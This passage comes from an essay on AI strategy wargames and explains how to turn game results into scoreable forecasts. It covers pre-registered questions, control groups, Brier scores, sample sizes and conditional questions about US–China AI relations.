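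Nothing in these two years tests the finding about preventive attacks, because neither government has had clear evidence that the other was one step from radically transformative AI. The events in this comparison were also chosen after they happened, and choosing different ones could make the games look better or worse.

### Making a game scoreable

An organiser can avoid this by writing the questions before the session. Each needs a deadline, a rule for deciding the answer and a named person outside the project to apply that rule. "Will the great powers cooperate on AI?" is too vague to judge, so an organiser could instead ask whether the American and Chinese governments will announce by 31 December 2027 that each may inspect some of the other's data centres. The questions shouldn't appear in the game materials, because players may treat them as hints.

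Players write down a probability for each question before the game and again straight afterwards. A second group of similar people reads the same briefing and answers at the same two times, but doesn't play. If both groups' estimates rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the briefing or a second look at the question probably caused the change. If only the players' estimates change, the game caused it. Experienced forecasters from outside the exercise can form a third group, which shows whether the players know anything that outsiders don't. The organiser should date all the answers and store them where nobody can edit them.

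The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − x)²

where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Armstrong gives an example that anyone can score, a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Role-play suggested a 42 per cent chance that the two would cancel their contract, and unaided judgement a 12 per cent chance. They cancelled it.

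| Forecast of cancellation | Score, since they cancelled | Score if they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Unaided judgement, 12% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Role-play did better here, even though it made the wrong outcome look more likely. One negotiation can't show that 42 per cent was the better forecast, because events with a 12 per cent chance sometimes happen.

Finding out whether playing a game improves forecasts can take many questions. Suppose a game raises players' forecasts from 20 to 45 per cent on a set of questions, and half of the events then happen. An organiser would need about 64 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only 30 per cent of the events happen, playing has made the forecasts slightly worse, and detecting that would take about 2,600 questions. AI questions are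 rarely independent, since many depend on how fast the technology advances. The best approach is for several organisers to share a list of questions and pool their results over some years.

Many of the most interesting results are conditional. The question "If an American company claims to have reached AGI, will the government demand access to the system within 90 days?" can be scored only if a company makes the claim. Otherwise it is void. About half the questions should therefore concern events in the next year or two that don't depend on anything else in the scenario. In a long series, the organiser can also use the games as a forecast. If governments nationalise a company in 12 of 40 runs, the series implies a 30 per cent chance of nationalisation, given the game's conditions.

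Real events don't always match the wording of a question. Green had five raters score each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Role-play forecasts still averaged 6.6, against 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for options chosen at random. Raters of an AI game should score forecasts the same way, without knowing which ones came from players.

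Scoring forecasts works badly for games meant as preparation. If officials play a game about a cyberattack, fix the weakness they found and prevent the attack, their forecast of an attack will score poorly. The organiser can ask players for two probabilities of an attack, one if the government changes nothing and one if it adopts their recommendations, and score only the forecast whose condition was met.
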